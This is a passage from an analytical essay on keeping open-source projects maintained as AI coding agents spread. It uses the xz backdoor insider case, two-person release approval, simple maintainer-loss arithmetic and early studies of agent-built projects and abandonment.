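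Somebody also has to take responsibility for what the project releases. After the attack, Collin reread the code and published his review notes and clean releases on 29 May 2024, according to Tukaani, the project's website. An agent could now do much of that reading. But users had just learned that one of the two maintainers was an impostor, and they probably trusted the new releases largely because of Collin's long public record. They would not have had that reason to trust an agent that Tan had been able to configure.

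Checks on insiders require at least a second person. The Intercept (2024) notes that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. A rule requiring two people to approve each release would have forced Tan to deceive Collin directly or recruit an accomplice. A maintainer's own agents can't act as the second person, because whoever controls them can overrule them.

A few people can meet these needs. Suppose each maintainer has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance of losing every maintainer within a year is then 10% for a project with one, 1% for a project with two, and 0.1% for a project with three. Maintainers who share an employer may leave together, so the real risks are higher, but the second and third maintainers still provide most of the protection.

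A smaller core also needs fewer newcomers to sustain it. Under the earlier stock-and-flow formula, if 10% of the core leaves each year and 1% of newcomers eventually join it, a core of 40 needs 400 newcomers a year and a core of three needs 30. If agents really let three people do the work of forty, a project could lose most of its newcomers and still replace its maintainers. It would have little room to lose more, because a project with three maintainers and ten newcomers a year would on average lose a maintainer every three or four years but find a successor only every ten.

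### Whether projects built by agents die sooner

Some people expect agents to fill open source with projects that nobody maintains. LeadDev's *AI-generated abandonware is hollowing out open source* (2026) argues that people care less about code they didn't write and that careless AI code is hard to maintain. Its main statistic comes from an audit of 947 commercial codebases, 93% of which contained open source components with no development in the past two years. Many of those components predate agents and some are finished, and the statistic doesn't compare projects built by agents with others.

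The projects that could provide the comparison are still young. Robbes and colleagues studied nearly 13,000 projects created after late August 2025, using data from early April 2026, so the oldest had existed for about seven months. Among the new projects that used agents, 41% had signs of AI help in more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older projects. The new projects also had fewer contributors than the older ones, perhaps because they are abandoned earlier, or only because they have had little time to attract people.

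The share of abandoned projects could also be misleading. If agents let people publish many weekend experiments, that share will rise even if every project that matters lasts as long as before. A fair comparison would take projects that had gained a similar number of users by six months, group them by the share of agent-written commits at that point, and record how long a person kept making decisions in each one.

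Under the stricter activity rule that Miller and colleagues used, a project counts as abandoned when two years of regular maintenance are followed by two years of inactivity. A project begun in September 2025 therefore could not count as abandoned before September 2029 unless its owner announced that it had ended. Researchers could get results now with a six-month rule, but it would count a project as active as long as its agents kept running.
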